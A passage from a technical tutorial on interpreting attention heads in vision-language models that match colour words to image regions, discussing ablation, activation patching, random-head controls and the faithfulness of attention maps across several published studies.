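Counting right and wrong answers misses effects too small to change the answer. A model gives every possible answer word a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The logit of "cup" minus the logit of "plate" measures how strongly the model favors "cup" over "plate". If disabling a head lowers this margin from 4 to 1, the model still answers "cup", but the head contributed to the margin.

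### Ways to disturb a head

Making a head's attention uniform gives every position it can read the same weight, so the head copies an average instead of selecting. In a region-based model with words as queries, each of the 36 boxes gets a weight of 1/36. In a VLM, making attention uniform over the whole prompt can also change how much the head adds to the hidden state. A head that normally puts 0.90 of its attention on an attention sink adds very little, but its uniform version would add a lot. It is safer to keep the 0.90 on the sink and spread only the weight on the image evenly over the patches.

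Setting the head's output to zero is simple, but the later layers never received a zero from this head in training and may fail for that reason alone. Replacing the output with its average over many pictures and questions avoids most of this problem. The average has to come from a balanced set, in which each box has each colour equally often, or it will still favour one colour.

Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the model on the red question, saves the head's output at the word "box", and puts it in place of the same output during the blue question. If the model uses this head to choose the box, the answer should move towards "a plate". The size of the move is

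$$R = \frac{M_{\text{blue}} - M_{\text{patched}}}{M_{\text{blue}} - M_{\text{red}}}$$

where *M* is the margin of "cup" over "plate". With margins of 4 for the blue question, −4 for the red one and 1 after patching, *R* is 3/8, or 0.375. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a value of 1 means that the answer follows the copied output completely. Above 0.5, the model in this example prefers the plate.

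Finally, the researcher can multiply the head's output by a number. A factor of 2 doubles the head's contribution, 0 removes it, and −1 reverses its sign.

| Intervention during the blue question | Prediction if the model uses the head to match colours | Sign of general damage |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention over the image, zero output or average output | The model can't choose between the cup and the plate, but still names one of them | It names things that aren't in the picture, or also fails the large question |
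| Output copied from the red question | The answer moves to "a plate" | "Cup" loses, but "plate" gains no more than other words |
| Output multiplied by 2 | The preference for "cup" grows | The answer breaks down or stops making sense |
| Output multiplied by −1 | The preference for "cup" shrinks or reverses | The same as in the first row |

General damage to the model is harder to recognise with yes/no questions. Suppose that LV_1_0, the head in the train example, marks the train's box as a match. Making its attention uniform should then change the answer to "Is the train blue?" from "yes" to "no" and leave the answer to "Is the train red?" at "no". A damaged model that answers "no" to every question would give the same two results. It is better to test the reverse by raising the box's weight on the colour word during the red question to the level it had during the blue question. If the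 model treats a high weight as a match, its answer should change from "no" to "yes", which a general tendency to answer "no" can't explain.

### Random heads as a control

Researchers should also run every intervention on random heads from the same layer, because disturbing an early layer affects everything after it, while disturbing the last layer affects very little. If they test several heads together, each random set should have the same number of heads in each layer as the tested set and leave out the heads under test. It also helps to choose random heads that put a similar amount of attention on the image. Heads that attend mostly to a sink token add almost nothing to the output, so disabling them is harmless and makes any other head look important by comparison.

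The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. With 10 random sets, the chosen heads would have the largest effect by chance 1 time in 11, or about 9%. A single head in a layer of 32 can be compared with the 31 others, and it would have the largest effect by chance 1 time in 32. In the reduced LXMERT, the layer has only three other heads, so the probability rises to 1 in 4.

### What happened when VisQA's users pruned heads

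VisQA can make a head's attention uniform, which Jaunet and colleagues call pruning. In their most relevant example, the model correctly answered "yes" to the question "Is the person wearing shorts?" Experts in the user study thought the model needed the link, described earlier, that the first LV layer makes between the word "shorts" and the box around the shorts. When Jaunet and colleagues pruned all four heads in this layer, the answer changed to "no". Attention also became flatter, and in some cases almost uniform, in the next layer of heads, which carry information from the objects back to the words.

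This fits the experts' hypothesis, but "no" was also the most common answer to questions of this type. A model that had lost all information from the image would probably give the same answer. Pruning the whole layer also left no other heads in it to serve as a control. A question such as "Is there a person?" would have shown whether the model could still use the image.

Another example with the same difficulty is a photograph of a woman holding a hair dryer that the object detector missed. Asked what she was holding, the model answered "remote control". Some heads linked "holding" and "woman" to boxes labelled "television" and "knob". After pruning, the model answered "cell phone". Jaunet and colleagues take this to confirm that the heads had pushed the model towards "remote control". That may be right, but "cell phone" is a more frequent answer in the training data, so the model may have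 defaulted to a common answer.

The largest of their tests concerns the word "and". Asked "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?" about a picture without knives, the model said "yes", although it correctly said that there were no knives when asked about them alone. Few heads attended to "and", but 19 attended strongly to "both". When Jaunet and colleagues pruned these 19, the model answered "no". They then tried the same pruning on the 34 questions in their evaluation set that contain "and":

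| | Original word order | The two words around "and" swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 62% correct | 64% correct |
| 19 heads pruned | 76% correct | 74% correct |

General damage rarely makes a model more accurate, so the improvement is more informative than a fall would have been. But it is small, since a rise from 62% to 76% on 34 questions is only five more correct answers. Even if no other answers got worse, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance 1 time in 16. Jaunet and colleagues don't report what happened when they pruned 19 other heads, or how this pruning affected questions without "and", so the 19 they did prune may have had some effect on "yes" answers in general. None of these tests involved LV_1_0 or a colour word.

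### Heads that help or hurt on colour questions

In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) tested single heads on colour questions in a much larger sample. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, another VLM of similar size, with 12,647 yes/no questions from GQA. About 1,500 of these ask about colour, such as "Is the shirt blue?", and the rest cover materials, three groups of objects, and actions and positions.

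One part of their work changed the picture instead of the question. If a shirt was black, they selected its pixels with a segmentation tool and had an image generator turn it blue, so that the correct answer to whether it was blue changed from "no" to "yes". They discarded about 10% of the edits, which had either failed or changed something else. This method disturbed the image much less than older methods did. For colour questions, the similarity between the vision encoder's representations of the edited and original pictures was 0.92, compared with 0.60 when they masked the region and 0.34 when they added strong random noise. Patching whole layers between the two versions suggested that LLaVA and InstructBLIP link words to attributes in roughly layers 9 to 15, slightly later than they link words to objects, so those layers are a reasonable place to start looking for a colour head.

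Wang and colleagues considered patching every head separately too expensive, so they used a quicker method for single heads. They replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. Heads whose loss most reduced this probability on correctly answered questions were "positive". Heads whose loss most raised it on wrongly answered questions were "negative". They then removed the ten strongest heads of either type and measured accuracy on the colour questions:

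| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 76.1% | 77.5% |
| Without 10 positive heads | 74.4% | 75.5% |
| Without 10 negative heads | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Without 10 random heads | 76.0% | 77.5% |
| Positive heads strengthened, negative heads weakened | 80.3% | 81.3% |

Removing the positive heads lowered LLaVA's accuracy by only 1.7 points, or about 26 of the 1,500 questions. Removing random heads had almost no effect, but the comparison favours the chosen heads because Wang and colleagues selected them on the same questions. This objection applies less to their results on another dataset, COCO-QA. After they rescaled heads chosen on GQA, accuracy on COCO-QA's colour questions rose from 80.5% to 82.4% for LLaVA and from 65.5% to 68.5% for InstructBLIP. Accuracy on object and location questions also rose by 1.1 to 1.7 points, so only part of the gain on colour questions can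 be specific to colour.

The lists of heads help to separate colour from other functions. Six of LLaVA's ten positive colour heads are not among the top ten for any other group of questions, which makes them the natural candidates for a colour test. One of them, head 29 of layer 11, is on the negative list for materials. The negative heads look much more general, since head 11 in each of layers 29, 30 and 31 is on the negative list for all seven groups. Removing the negative heads accounts for most of the improvement in LLaVA, so most of the improvement probably has little to do with colour.

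For InstructBLIP, four of the ten positive colour heads are also on its negative colour list. General damage could produce this overlap. If losing a head makes the model less certain about everything, the probability of the correct answer might fall from 0.9 to 0.8 on questions the model had answered correctly and rise from 0.1 to 0.2 on those it had answered incorrectly. The head would then count as helpful for the first group and harmful for the second.

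Replacing a head's output with the average of the other heads' outputs may itself also cause damage. Each head's output passes through its own part of a learned matrix, so the same vector can have quite different effects in different heads. The head's own average output over many questions would be a better replacement.

Wang and colleagues also measured where the heads attend. In LLaVA, the positive heads for animal questions put 84% of their attention inside the box around the relevant object, compared with 7% for the negative heads. For action questions, the figures were 87% and 16%. They don't report this measurement for colour questions.

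### Inverting and amplifying colour heads

The strongest effects on colour come from captioning experiments. *Head pursuit* ranks heads by how well their outputs on the image patches can be represented as a combination of the directions that the model uses to produce colour words. The researchers then multiplied the outputs of the top heads by −1 or 5 while LLaVA-NeXT-7B wrote one-sentence captions for photographs from Flickr30k.

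The table below gives the number of colour words in the captions, scaled so that the number before the intervention is 1.00. The figures for random heads are medians over ten sets from the same layers.

| | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour heads × −1 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Random heads × −1 | 1.09 | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| Colour heads × 5 | 1.53 | 1.39 | 2.44 |
| Random heads × 5 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.96 |

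With 16 colour heads inverted, the captions remained usable and scored 91% of the original on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. The caption "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" lost the word "pink" but still mentioned the dog and the sweater. When the researchers amplified the heads instead, the caption became "A black and brown dog wearing a pink sweater".

These results are very good by the standards set out above, because the effect is large and specific, it reverses when the factor changes sign, and random heads don't produce it. A head that passed such a test would certainly be involved in colour. But the researchers counted colour words without checking whether the colours were right, so heads that just make the model more likely to mention colours could produce the same numbers. The captioning prompt also named no colour, so no head had a colour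 word to match with an object. The question pairs would be needed to test whether any of these heads affects the choice between a blue box and a red one.

The results for Gemma3-12B show why a measure of general quality is necessary. Inverting eight colour heads reduced colour words to 0.33 of the original and left the CIDEr score at 97%. Inverting 32 random heads reduced colour words to 0.27, but the CIDEr score fell to 25%. Colour words fell in the second case because the model had stopped writing good captions, but without the CIDEr score the random heads would have looked like colour heads.

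### Patching heads in BLIP and LLaVA

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) used patching and compared two models that combine words and images differently. BLIP has separate cross-attention heads in which words are the queries and image patches are the keys, while LLaVA-1.5-7B puts words and image patches in one sequence.

They asked questions with two possible answers about pairs of pictures that differed in one respect. For example, they asked whether a picture showed a puppy or a goat, using one picture of a puppy lying on grass and one of a goat lying on grass. They ran the model on both pictures, copied the output of one head from the puppy run into the goat run, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards "puppy". In a second version, they kept the picture the same and replaced both answer options in the question with wrong ones. They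 used 500 examples for each of three tasks, which covered subjects, verbs and objects; facial expressions; and the states of things.

In BLIP, three heads had unusually large effects across the tasks. One of them, head 0 of layer 3, mattered whether the picture or the words changed. Its attention map linked the answer word to the patches showing the corresponding object. When the answer was an emotion, the head attended to the mouth. Identifying a colour head would require both kinds of evidence, because the intervention shows that the model uses the head and the attention map suggests what for.

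In LLaVA, by contrast, copying a single head's output at the answer word had almost no effect, changing the logits by at most 0.016 on average. The effect was up to 0.4 at the label that opens the model's turn, at the end of the prompt. The heads that mattered there across tasks mostly reduced the weight on the few patches that dominate the average attention map and spread their attention evenly over the others. They did not attend to the relevant object. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention heads ground words in the image but that LLaVA's self-attention heads do not.

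The difference between the models is clear for the heads they tested, but the conclusion is probably too strong for LLaVA in general. Kang and colleagues found individual heads in the same model that pick out a described object, and Wang and colleagues found that the heads that help with animal questions attend mostly to the animal. None of Wang and colleagues' ten positive colour heads is on Golovanevsky and colleagues' list of important heads in LLaVA. The two groups used different questions, and one replaced each head's output everywhere while the other changed it at a single position.

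The attribute questions also don't isolate colour. Golovanevsky and colleagues combined colour with shape and texture, and their example question is about whether a building is modern or ancient. Averaging over all these questions could hide the effect of a head that mattered only for blue and red.

### When removing one head changes nothing

The tiny effects at LLaVA's answer words don't rule out that heads there carry information about the image, because several heads may carry the same information. Gandikota and colleagues found a very large effect at the attribute word in Qwen3-VL when they copied the outputs of 16 heads together. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that removing a single head rarely mattered, and that the effect appeared only when many heads were removed.

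Suppose three heads each add 2 to the margin of "cup" over "plate", and nothing else distinguishes the two answers. With all three heads, the margin is 6. Without one of them, it is 4, and the model still answers "a cup" every time. Without any of them, it is 0, and the model picks between the two answers at random. A researcher who removed the heads one at a time and looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model uses none of them. Measuring the margin would have shown the loss here, but even the margin can stay the same if a later head responds more strongly when an earlier one is missing.

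*Head pursuit* reports two large drops in accuracy that appeared only when the researchers inverted more than eight heads. When they inverted heads chosen for recognising textures, LLaVA-NeXT-7B kept 101% of its original accuracy with 8 heads inverted, 94% with 16 and 58% with 32. With 32 random heads inverted, it kept 96%. On handwritten digits, LLaVA-NeXT-13B kept 97% of its accuracy with 8 heads inverted, 26% with 16 and none with 32.

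An unchanged answer after a researcher disables one selective head is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use that head. The next step is to rank the selective heads by their contrasts on one set of pictures and disable the top 2, 4, 8 and 16 on another. The sets of randomly chosen heads used for comparison have to be the same sizes, since removing many heads can damage a model whatever those heads do, as it did in Gemma3.

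A large effect from disabling a group of heads doesn't show which heads matter. To test one head, the researcher can disable the whole group and then restore only that head. In the example with three heads, restoring any one raises the margin from 0 to 2, so each can support the correct answer without the others. If neither removing a head nor restoring it has any effect, the evidence that the head doesn't matter is much stronger, at least for questions of this kind.

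Patching one head at a time has the same problem. If three heads indicate the blue box and a patch makes one of them indicate the red box, the other two can still decide the answer, so the researcher should also patch all three together.

### Following the word or checking the image

A model can use a head that is sensitive to the colour word even if the head never compares the word with the image. The copying heads in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* are an example. If someone asks the model to describe "the red train" when the train is blue, such a head makes the model more likely to describe a red train.

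If the answer has to contain a colour, patching such a head from a "blue" prompt to a "red" one could move the answer from "blue" to "red", just as colour matching might. The questions about the cup and the plate reduce this risk because their answers contain no colour. Two further tests separate copying from matching more directly:

| Test | Head that copies the colour word | Head that matches the word with the image |
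|---|---|---|
| Disable the head when the prompt names a wrong colour | The model repeats the wrong colour less often | The model repeats it equally often or more often |
| Keep the question and copy the head's output from a picture in which the boxes have swapped colours | Little or no change | The answer moves to the object beside the other box |

The second test is more useful because it keeps every word the same, and it needs only the recoloured pictures from the four-cell design. In BLIP, Golovanevsky and colleagues found that head 11 of layer 0 had a large effect when they changed the words but not when they changed the picture, whereas head 0 of layer 3 had a large effect in both cases. If the changed words had been colours, only head 0 of layer 3 would still be a candidate for matching them to objects.

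## Attribute information that the attention map does not show

A head can help the model distinguish "Is the train blue?" from "Is the train red?" even if its attention map is the same for both questions. The map shows how much the head attends to each position, but not what information it copies from there. If the answer changes but the map doesn't, the model may have used the colour word in that head, in another head or in a later layer.

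### Equal weights, different outputs

Take an invented head in a region-based model, with objects as queries. In both runs, the train's box puts 0.6 of its attention on the colour word and 0.4 on the rest of the question. Suppose that the value vector is (1, 0) for "blue", (0, 1) for "red" and (0, 0) for every other word. The head's output, the weighted sum of these vectors, is then

$$o_{\text{blue}} = 0.6\,(1, 0) + 0.4\,(0, 0) = (0.6,\ 0)$$

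$$o_{\text{red}} = 0.6\,(0, 1) + 0.4\,(0, 0) = (0,\ 0.6)$$

The difference map is zero, but the head copies "blue" to the box in one run and "red" in the other. A later layer can then compare the copied word with the box's colour, even though the head would fail the interaction contrast.

The change in any head's output has two parts. With unmarked symbols for the blue question and primed symbols for the red one,

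$$o'_i - o_i = \sum_j (\alpha'_{ij} - \alpha_{ij})\, v_j + \sum_j \alpha'_{ij}\,(v'_j - v_j)$$

The first sum comes from the changed weights, which the difference map shows, and the second comes from the changed value vectors, which it doesn't show. The map can also change when the output hardly does, if weight moves from one patch of the train to another with nearly the same value vector.

### What stays fixed when the image comes first

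In a VLM that places the image before the question, the patches can't read the question, so their value vectors are the same in both runs. The second sum is therefore zero over the image. If a head also gives every patch the same weight in both runs, it reads exactly the same information from the image. (It can still copy something different from the text, for instance if "box" puts 0.3 on the colour word each time.)

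The invented example below illustrates this with the questions "What colour is the left-hand train?" and "What size is the left-hand train?". For both questions, the head puts 0.8 of its attention on the train and 0.2 on the platform. In each vector, the first number stands for "blue" and the second for "large".

| Prompt | Value vector at the train | Value vector at the platform | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
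| Image first, colour question | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (1.6, 1.8) |
| Image first, size question | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (1.6, 1.8) |
| Colour question first | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (2.4, 1.0) |
| Size question first | (1, 3) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 2.6) |

When the image comes before the question, the head copies the train's colour and size together, whichever one the question asks about. The model can still answer both questions, because the last position also has information about the question, and a later layer can use that information to select one attribute. Alternatively, the colour question could increase the weight on the train in another head, whose value vectors carry mostly colour. In either case, the first head's attention map would be the same for both questions.

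Attention heads in current models share value vectors. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes how the 28 heads in each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B share four sets of keys and values. Seven heads therefore use the same value vectors but have different queries. If two of them have the same attention map, they return the same vector, although each then passes it through its own part of the output matrix.

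### Where a head reads and what it passes on

In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured attention heads' reading and output separately in four VLMs, two from InternVL3.5 and two from Qwen3-VL. Each prompt named a kind of object, such as a zebra, and contained several photographs, only one of which showed it. The researchers examined every head at the last mention of the object's name.

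The first ranking measured how often each head gave the right photograph the most attention. The best "pointer" head in each model did so in 87% to 92% of cases, compared with 18% by chance. The second ranking ignored the attention map and measured how well a small retrieval model, trained on each head's output, could identify the photograph. Heads that did well on this second measure are called "writers".

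Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 pointers were also among the top 100 writers. Two unrelated rankings of Qwen3-VL-8B's 1,152 heads would share about nine of their top 100, so reading and output are related but far from interchangeable. Part of the mismatch may come from the measurements, because pointers were scored on selecting among the photographs in the prompt and writers on selecting among 1,200. Disabling the heads that appeared on both lists affected the answers most consistently.

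*Counting Circuits* (2026) reports a similar split for counting. Some heads paid relatively little attention to the image, but their outputs matched the correct number. Others put more than half of their attention on the image and extracted object features, but their outputs didn't directly contain the number. Neither study tested attributes such as colour, but both show that choosing heads by their attention maps alone can miss heads whose outputs contain the relevant information.

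### Colour answers in LLaVA

Yu and Ananiadou's early account of colour answers, described in the first section, is that in LLaVA's most important heads the query-key match finds the animal and the values carry its colour. In the hidden states that these heads read, the correct animal had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.318 at the 20 most important positions, compared with 0.0004 for a different animal. The colour was present before the first layer of the language model. When they translated the image vectors at those positions directly into words, the correct colour scored 0.455 and a random colour 0.013. The model therefore represents the dog's colour without needing the question, which it uses only to retrieve that colour.

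They also replaced 1,000 photographs with sentences such as "Dog is brown" and put the same questions to Vicuna, the language model LLaVA was built from. When the question named a different animal, attention to the colour word fell by 64%, from 0.768 to 0.279, compared with 30% for the photographs. Much of the attention to an animal in a photograph may not depend on the question, perhaps because the animal is the most conspicuous thing there. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same whether LLaVA read the colour from a sentence or from a photograph.

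Yu and Ananiadou's evidence has a few weaknesses. They chose the positions by how much each one raised the probability of the correct colour, so they were bound to find some colour information there. The preference for the correct colour over a random one was also small for photographs, at 0.09 in log probability, compared with 2.56 for sentences. And they didn't copy value vectors from one run to another, so they didn't show that the answer changes with the vectors.

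Their account also does not explain how LLaVA selects the attribute. Like the colour question, "What is the animal in this picture?" drew most of the attention to the animal. The value vectors at those patches were the same for both questions because LLaVA receives the image first. The word "dog" must have come from other heads, from a different distribution of attention among the patches, or from later layers.

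### Later evidence on matching and reading

Gandikota and colleagues copied value vectors between runs of Qwen3-VL-8B, using the strips of shapes and letters from the first section. They found that the heads that match the request with the image are mostly different from those that fetch the answer. In the table, the first run supplies the copied vectors and the second receives them.

| Heads | What they copied | Result in the second run |
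|---|---|---|
| 16 heads at the shape word, layers 15–21 | Image values | The answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases |
| 32 heads at the last position, layers 19–34 | Queries | The model gave the letter in the panel that the first run had selected, in 74.0% of cases |
| The same 32 heads at the last position | Image values | The model selected its own panel but gave the letter from the first image, in 93.7% of cases |

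The heads at the shape word find the correct panel and encode its location, but not the letter. A third group of 16 heads moves the location to the last position, where the 32 "gaze heads" use it to retrieve the letter.

This confirms the part of Yu and Ananiadou's account about values, at least for letters, since changing the values changes the answer. It revises the other part, because the model compares the requested shape with the image earlier, at the shape word, and the heads that fetch the answer use a location to find it. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) supports the matching step more broadly. It reports that in eleven VLMs, a small subset of heads links text descriptions to image regions and affects the output.

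The model can also answer correctly without the attention shown in the map at the last position. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the gaze heads from the image, the model still gave the correct letter in 88.2% of cases, because positions between the shape word and the last position had also taken information from the image. Blocking both routes reduced accuracy to 2.6%.

In another of their experiments, the answer changed although what the model read stayed almost the same. They asked "What shape is the green marker?" about pictures of coloured shapes, in English, German, French and Chinese. They then converted the gaze heads' outputs into scores for words and compared the scores between runs. The similarity was 0.95 when the picture was the same but the language differed, and 0.50 when the language was the same but the picture differed (1 would mean identical proportions). A separate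 group of 16 heads supplied the language. Copying the outputs of those heads from one run into another changed the language of the answer in 95.3% of cases and never transferred the shape from the other picture.

The model thus read the same concept each time, and later steps turned it into "circle" or "cercle". Colour and size may work differently because they are two facts about the train rather than two words for the same fact. Gandikota and colleagues found that the heads that fetch a shape or a drawn object are partly different from those that fetch a letter. A researcher who compares a colour question with a size question should therefore check whether different heads read the train, even if each head that reads it keeps the same target.

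### Binding features through position

A model that answers questions about a red square and a blue circle has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape, which is known as the binding problem. In the 2026 version of *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues studied this problem in seven VLMs from the Qwen and LLaVA families. They showed the models several coloured shapes and an unfinished sentence that listed all but one of them, such as "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a". The models had to complete it with the missing shape and its colour, in this case "green triangle".

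They found that the models keep track of objects with what they call position IDs. A position ID is a vector that stands for a place in the arrangement, whatever object is there. Three groups of heads use these vectors in turn:

| Heads | Where they act | What they do | Layers in Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval heads | At the words that describe an object | Find the object by its features and return its position ID | 12–16 |
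| ID selection heads | At the last position | Select the position ID of the object to describe next | 18–19 |
| Feature retrieval heads | At the last position | Use the position ID to find the object's patches and read its colour and shape | 20–27 |

To test this on more realistic pictures, they generated scenes with two 3D animals of different colours and replaced one animal's position ID with the other's. This steered the model to the other animal in more than 79% of cases, for every group of heads and every model. That figure is somewhat optimistic because they tried many intervention strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best combination.

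The most relevant test for attributes used the question "In this image what is the color of the [shape]?". Assouel and colleagues swapped the position IDs in the keys of two objects, and the models then tended to give the colour of the wrong object. In the 2025 version of *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, the swap worked in 93% to 99% of cases for Qwen2-VL from layer 21 onwards, where the feature retrieval heads are, and far less often in earlier layers. If those heads had matched on the shape itself, changing the position ID should have made little difference. The 2026 version reports the same effect in two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, so the match that Yu and Ananiadou measured at the last position may partly have been with the animal's location.

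A late head can therefore pass the colour test's interaction contrast without comparing any colours. When "blue" becomes "red", an earlier head finds a different box, and the late head attends to that box's location. Question 7 in the set of eight would identify such a head, because "the large box" leads to the same position ID as "the blue box". Likewise, "What colour is the square?" and "What size is the square?" lead to the same position ID, so the feature retrieval heads should attend to the same location for both.

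Position IDs are less distinct when objects share features, and models then make more mistakes. In the 2025 version, Qwen2-VL's accuracy on grids of nine objects was 99% when every object had its own colour and shape and 89% when objects shared them. On grids of 16 objects, it fell from 79% to 59%. Replacing the hidden state at the last position with an average from the pictures without shared features recovered about half of each loss. Test pictures should therefore not repeat colours or shapes unless the test is about the effect of shared features.

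### When the question changes the image representation

If the question comes before the image, the image patches can attend to it, so their value vectors can differ between two questions. Song and colleagues tested how much the image representation changes in this arrangement, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on the drawings of coloured shapes described earlier. They measured hidden states, not attention weights.

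They first tested whether an object's patches contain information about its relevance to the question. They used counting questions, yes/no questions and questions about position, such as "What shapes are above the green square?". For each layer and task, they trained a probe (a simple classifier) to predict from an object's patches whether the object was relevant to the question. Accuracy was near chance (50%) in the first layers and peaked in the middle to late layers.

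They also trained probes on the same pictures preceded by no text, by a description of the objects in the picture, or by a description of three objects that weren't there. All of these probes stayed at chance. Text that merely mentions objects is therefore not enough to raise a probe above chance, and the probe isn't just picking out objects that look unusual.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Song and colleagues also changed the hidden states directly, a method called steering. They took pairs of questions such as "How many red shapes are there in the image?" and "How many blue shapes are there in the image?", and asked both about a picture with a red heart and nothing blue. The heart is relevant only to the first question. They subtracted the heart's hidden states for the second question from those for the first, and averaged the differences over many pictures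 to get a vector that stands for "relevant".

They then added this vector to objects that weren't relevant, or subtracted it from objects that were. For example, if a picture contains one green shape and the question is how many shapes are green, adding the vector to a blue cross should change the answer from 1 to 2. In Qwen2.5-VL, steering changed the answer as intended in about 60% of cases for counting and nearly always for the other two tasks. Random vectors of the same length did worse.

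Random vectors can give the intended result by damaging the representation, for example by turning a count of 1 into 0. To limit this, Song and colleagues kept the steering strength below the level at which random vectors began to succeed. Vectors from one task mostly worked on the others, but vectors from the position questions did poorly on counting. Vectors from the drawings also worked on the 100 COCO photographs.

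Only one colour in the red and blue pair is in the picture, so the resulting vector could partly represent whether the named colour is present. The pairs for position questions avoid this problem by switching "left" and "right" around a fixed object. Their vectors transferred to the yes/no questions, so presence alone can't explain the whole result.

The second part of the study is more relevant to the difference between colour and size. Song and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all red objects and subtracted the average over all objects to get a direction for "red". They did the same for the other colours and shapes, using no text for any of them. They could then measure how strongly an object's patches represented its own colour under different prompts.

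A prompt to focus on colour or shape strengthened the representation of that attribute for each object, compared with a prompt that described everything in the picture. The effect was larger for shape. When the picture contained a single object, the late-layer representations of same-coloured objects were more alike under the question "What is the color of this object?" than under "What is the shape of this object?", but shape influenced the representations more than colour did under both questions. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* describes a related effect in a vision transformer that receives the question as an input. The transformer's middle layer separates scenes that contain the object named in the question from scenes that don't.

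To find out whether the strengthened colour affects the answer, Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's hidden states from a chosen layer onwards. They measured the logit of its colour minus the logit of the other object's colour. Freezing lowered this margin whichever layer it started from, even in the last layers. The model became less confident in the correct colour, but it may still have answered correctly.

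Freezing also stops every other later change to those patches, so it can't show that the strengthened colour was responsible. In a more specific experiment, adding the direction for the relevant object's colour to that object's patches raised the margin, and subtracting it lowered the margin. Making the same changes to the other object's patches had a much smaller effect.

These results show that a question can change what the image positions contain, including how strongly they represent colour, but not that any attention map stayed the same while this happened. The image positions could only have received information about the question through attention. Their changed hidden states also produce different keys, which can change the maps of later heads. Song and colleagues note that they relied mainly on simple drawings in fixed layouts and measured only colour and shape. They also say that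 the relevance signal may not be the only mechanism, especially for counting.

### Checks when the answer changes but the map does not

The researcher should first compare every head, including those other than the one whose attention did not change, because several heads can carry the same information about the image. The comparison should cover the attribute word, the noun after it and the last position.

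For a head whose map doesn't change, the researcher can save the value vectors and calculate the two sums from the start of this section separately for image and text positions. If the image comes before the question, the second sum over the image positions must be zero, apart from rounding error. If it isn't, the two prompts differ somewhere before the question. A large second sum over the text positions means that the head copies different words with the same weights.

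Next, the researcher can test whether the answer depends on any change in attention to the image. In the cup and plate example, the researcher would run the model on the red question while forcing every head to distribute its attention over the patches as it did for the blue question. Each head's total weight on the image should stay at its level for the red question, so that the test changes only how the head divides that weight among the patches.

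| Kind of prompt | The answer is still "a plate" | The answer becomes "a cup" |
|---|---|---|
| Image first | The model doesn't need to divide its attention among the patches differently to tell the questions apart | The difference depends on at least one head's attention to the patches |
| Question first, or a region-based model | The changed values in the image may be enough | The changed values alone are not enough |

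If the answer changes to "a cup", the researcher can restore the original attention weights in groups of heads until the answer changes back to "a plate", which identifies the heads that matter. If the answer stays "a plate" in a question-first prompt, the next run should also copy the image values from the blue question. If the answer then changes to "a cup", the red question had acted through the image values.

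A probe can show whether a head's output contains both the colour and the size of a train when the question asks about only one of them. The researcher trains one probe for colour and another for size, then tests them on new pictures in which neither attribute can be guessed from the object or its position. Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can do by chance. If both probes work equally well for the colour question and the size question, the head probably copies the two attributes together, and another part of the model selects the one the question names.

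To find where the model selects the attribute, the researcher can copy the hidden state at the last position from the colour question into the size question, one layer at a time. Gandikota and colleagues did this with their strips of letters. Up to layer 20, copying left the answer unchanged in at least 99.6% of cases. From layers 23 to 29, it transferred the location, and the model gave the letter at that location in its own image. From layer 30, it transferred the letter itself in at least 95% of cases. For the two train questions, copying at an early layer should leave the answer as "large", and copying at a late layer should change it to "blue". The selection must affect the last position by the layer where the answer switches.

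## Deciding whether the map explains the answer

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is the train blue?", and one head's attention map shows the word "blue" attending mostly to the train. The map is a *plausible* explanation if it looks right to a person, and a *faithful* one if it shows what produced the answer. If the model answered "yes" only because that was the usual answer to such questions in training, the map is plausible but not faithful. If the model relied on a large area of blue sky instead of the train, a map that highlights the sky is faithful even though it looks wrong, and it is more useful than the plausible map for finding the model's faults.

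Plausibility tests compare a map with human judgement, for instance by checking whether its highest weight falls inside a box that a person drew around the relevant object. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) warn in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* that such tests can give a map a high score for highlighting a conspicuous object, regardless of how the model used it. A faithfulness test has to change something in the picture or the model and record what happens to the answer.

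### From "this head tracks the colour word" to "this map explains the answer"

A head can match colour words to objects without its map explaining any particular answer. Getting from one claim to the other takes five premises:

| Premise | How it can fail | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The head links the colour word to objects of that colour | The map follows the wording, the answer or whichever object the question is about | Interaction contrast on new pictures, colours and wordings |
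| The weights show what the head passes on | The difference is in the value vectors, or most of the weight is on a sink | Compare the head's output for the two questions, as well as its map |
| The model's answers depend on that output | Other heads carry the same information, or later layers ignore it | Disable or patch the head, alone and in a group, with random heads as a control |
| This particular answer depends on it | The head matters for other questions but not for this one | Repeat the intervention on this question |
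| A high weight counts in favour of the answer | The highlighted object made the model less confident | Remove the object or lower the weight, and check the direction of the change |

Jaunet and colleagues' picture is some evidence that the first premise holds for LV_1_0, the head in the train comparison, but they report no test of the other four premises for that head.

A caption can also misdescribe what LV_1_0 does. The boxes are the queries in this head, so if a researcher tinted each box by the weight it gives to "blue" and laid the result over the photograph, the picture would show only which boxes attend to the colour word. A caption such as "the model looked here" would be wrong, even though the picture would look like a map of where the model searched for something blue.

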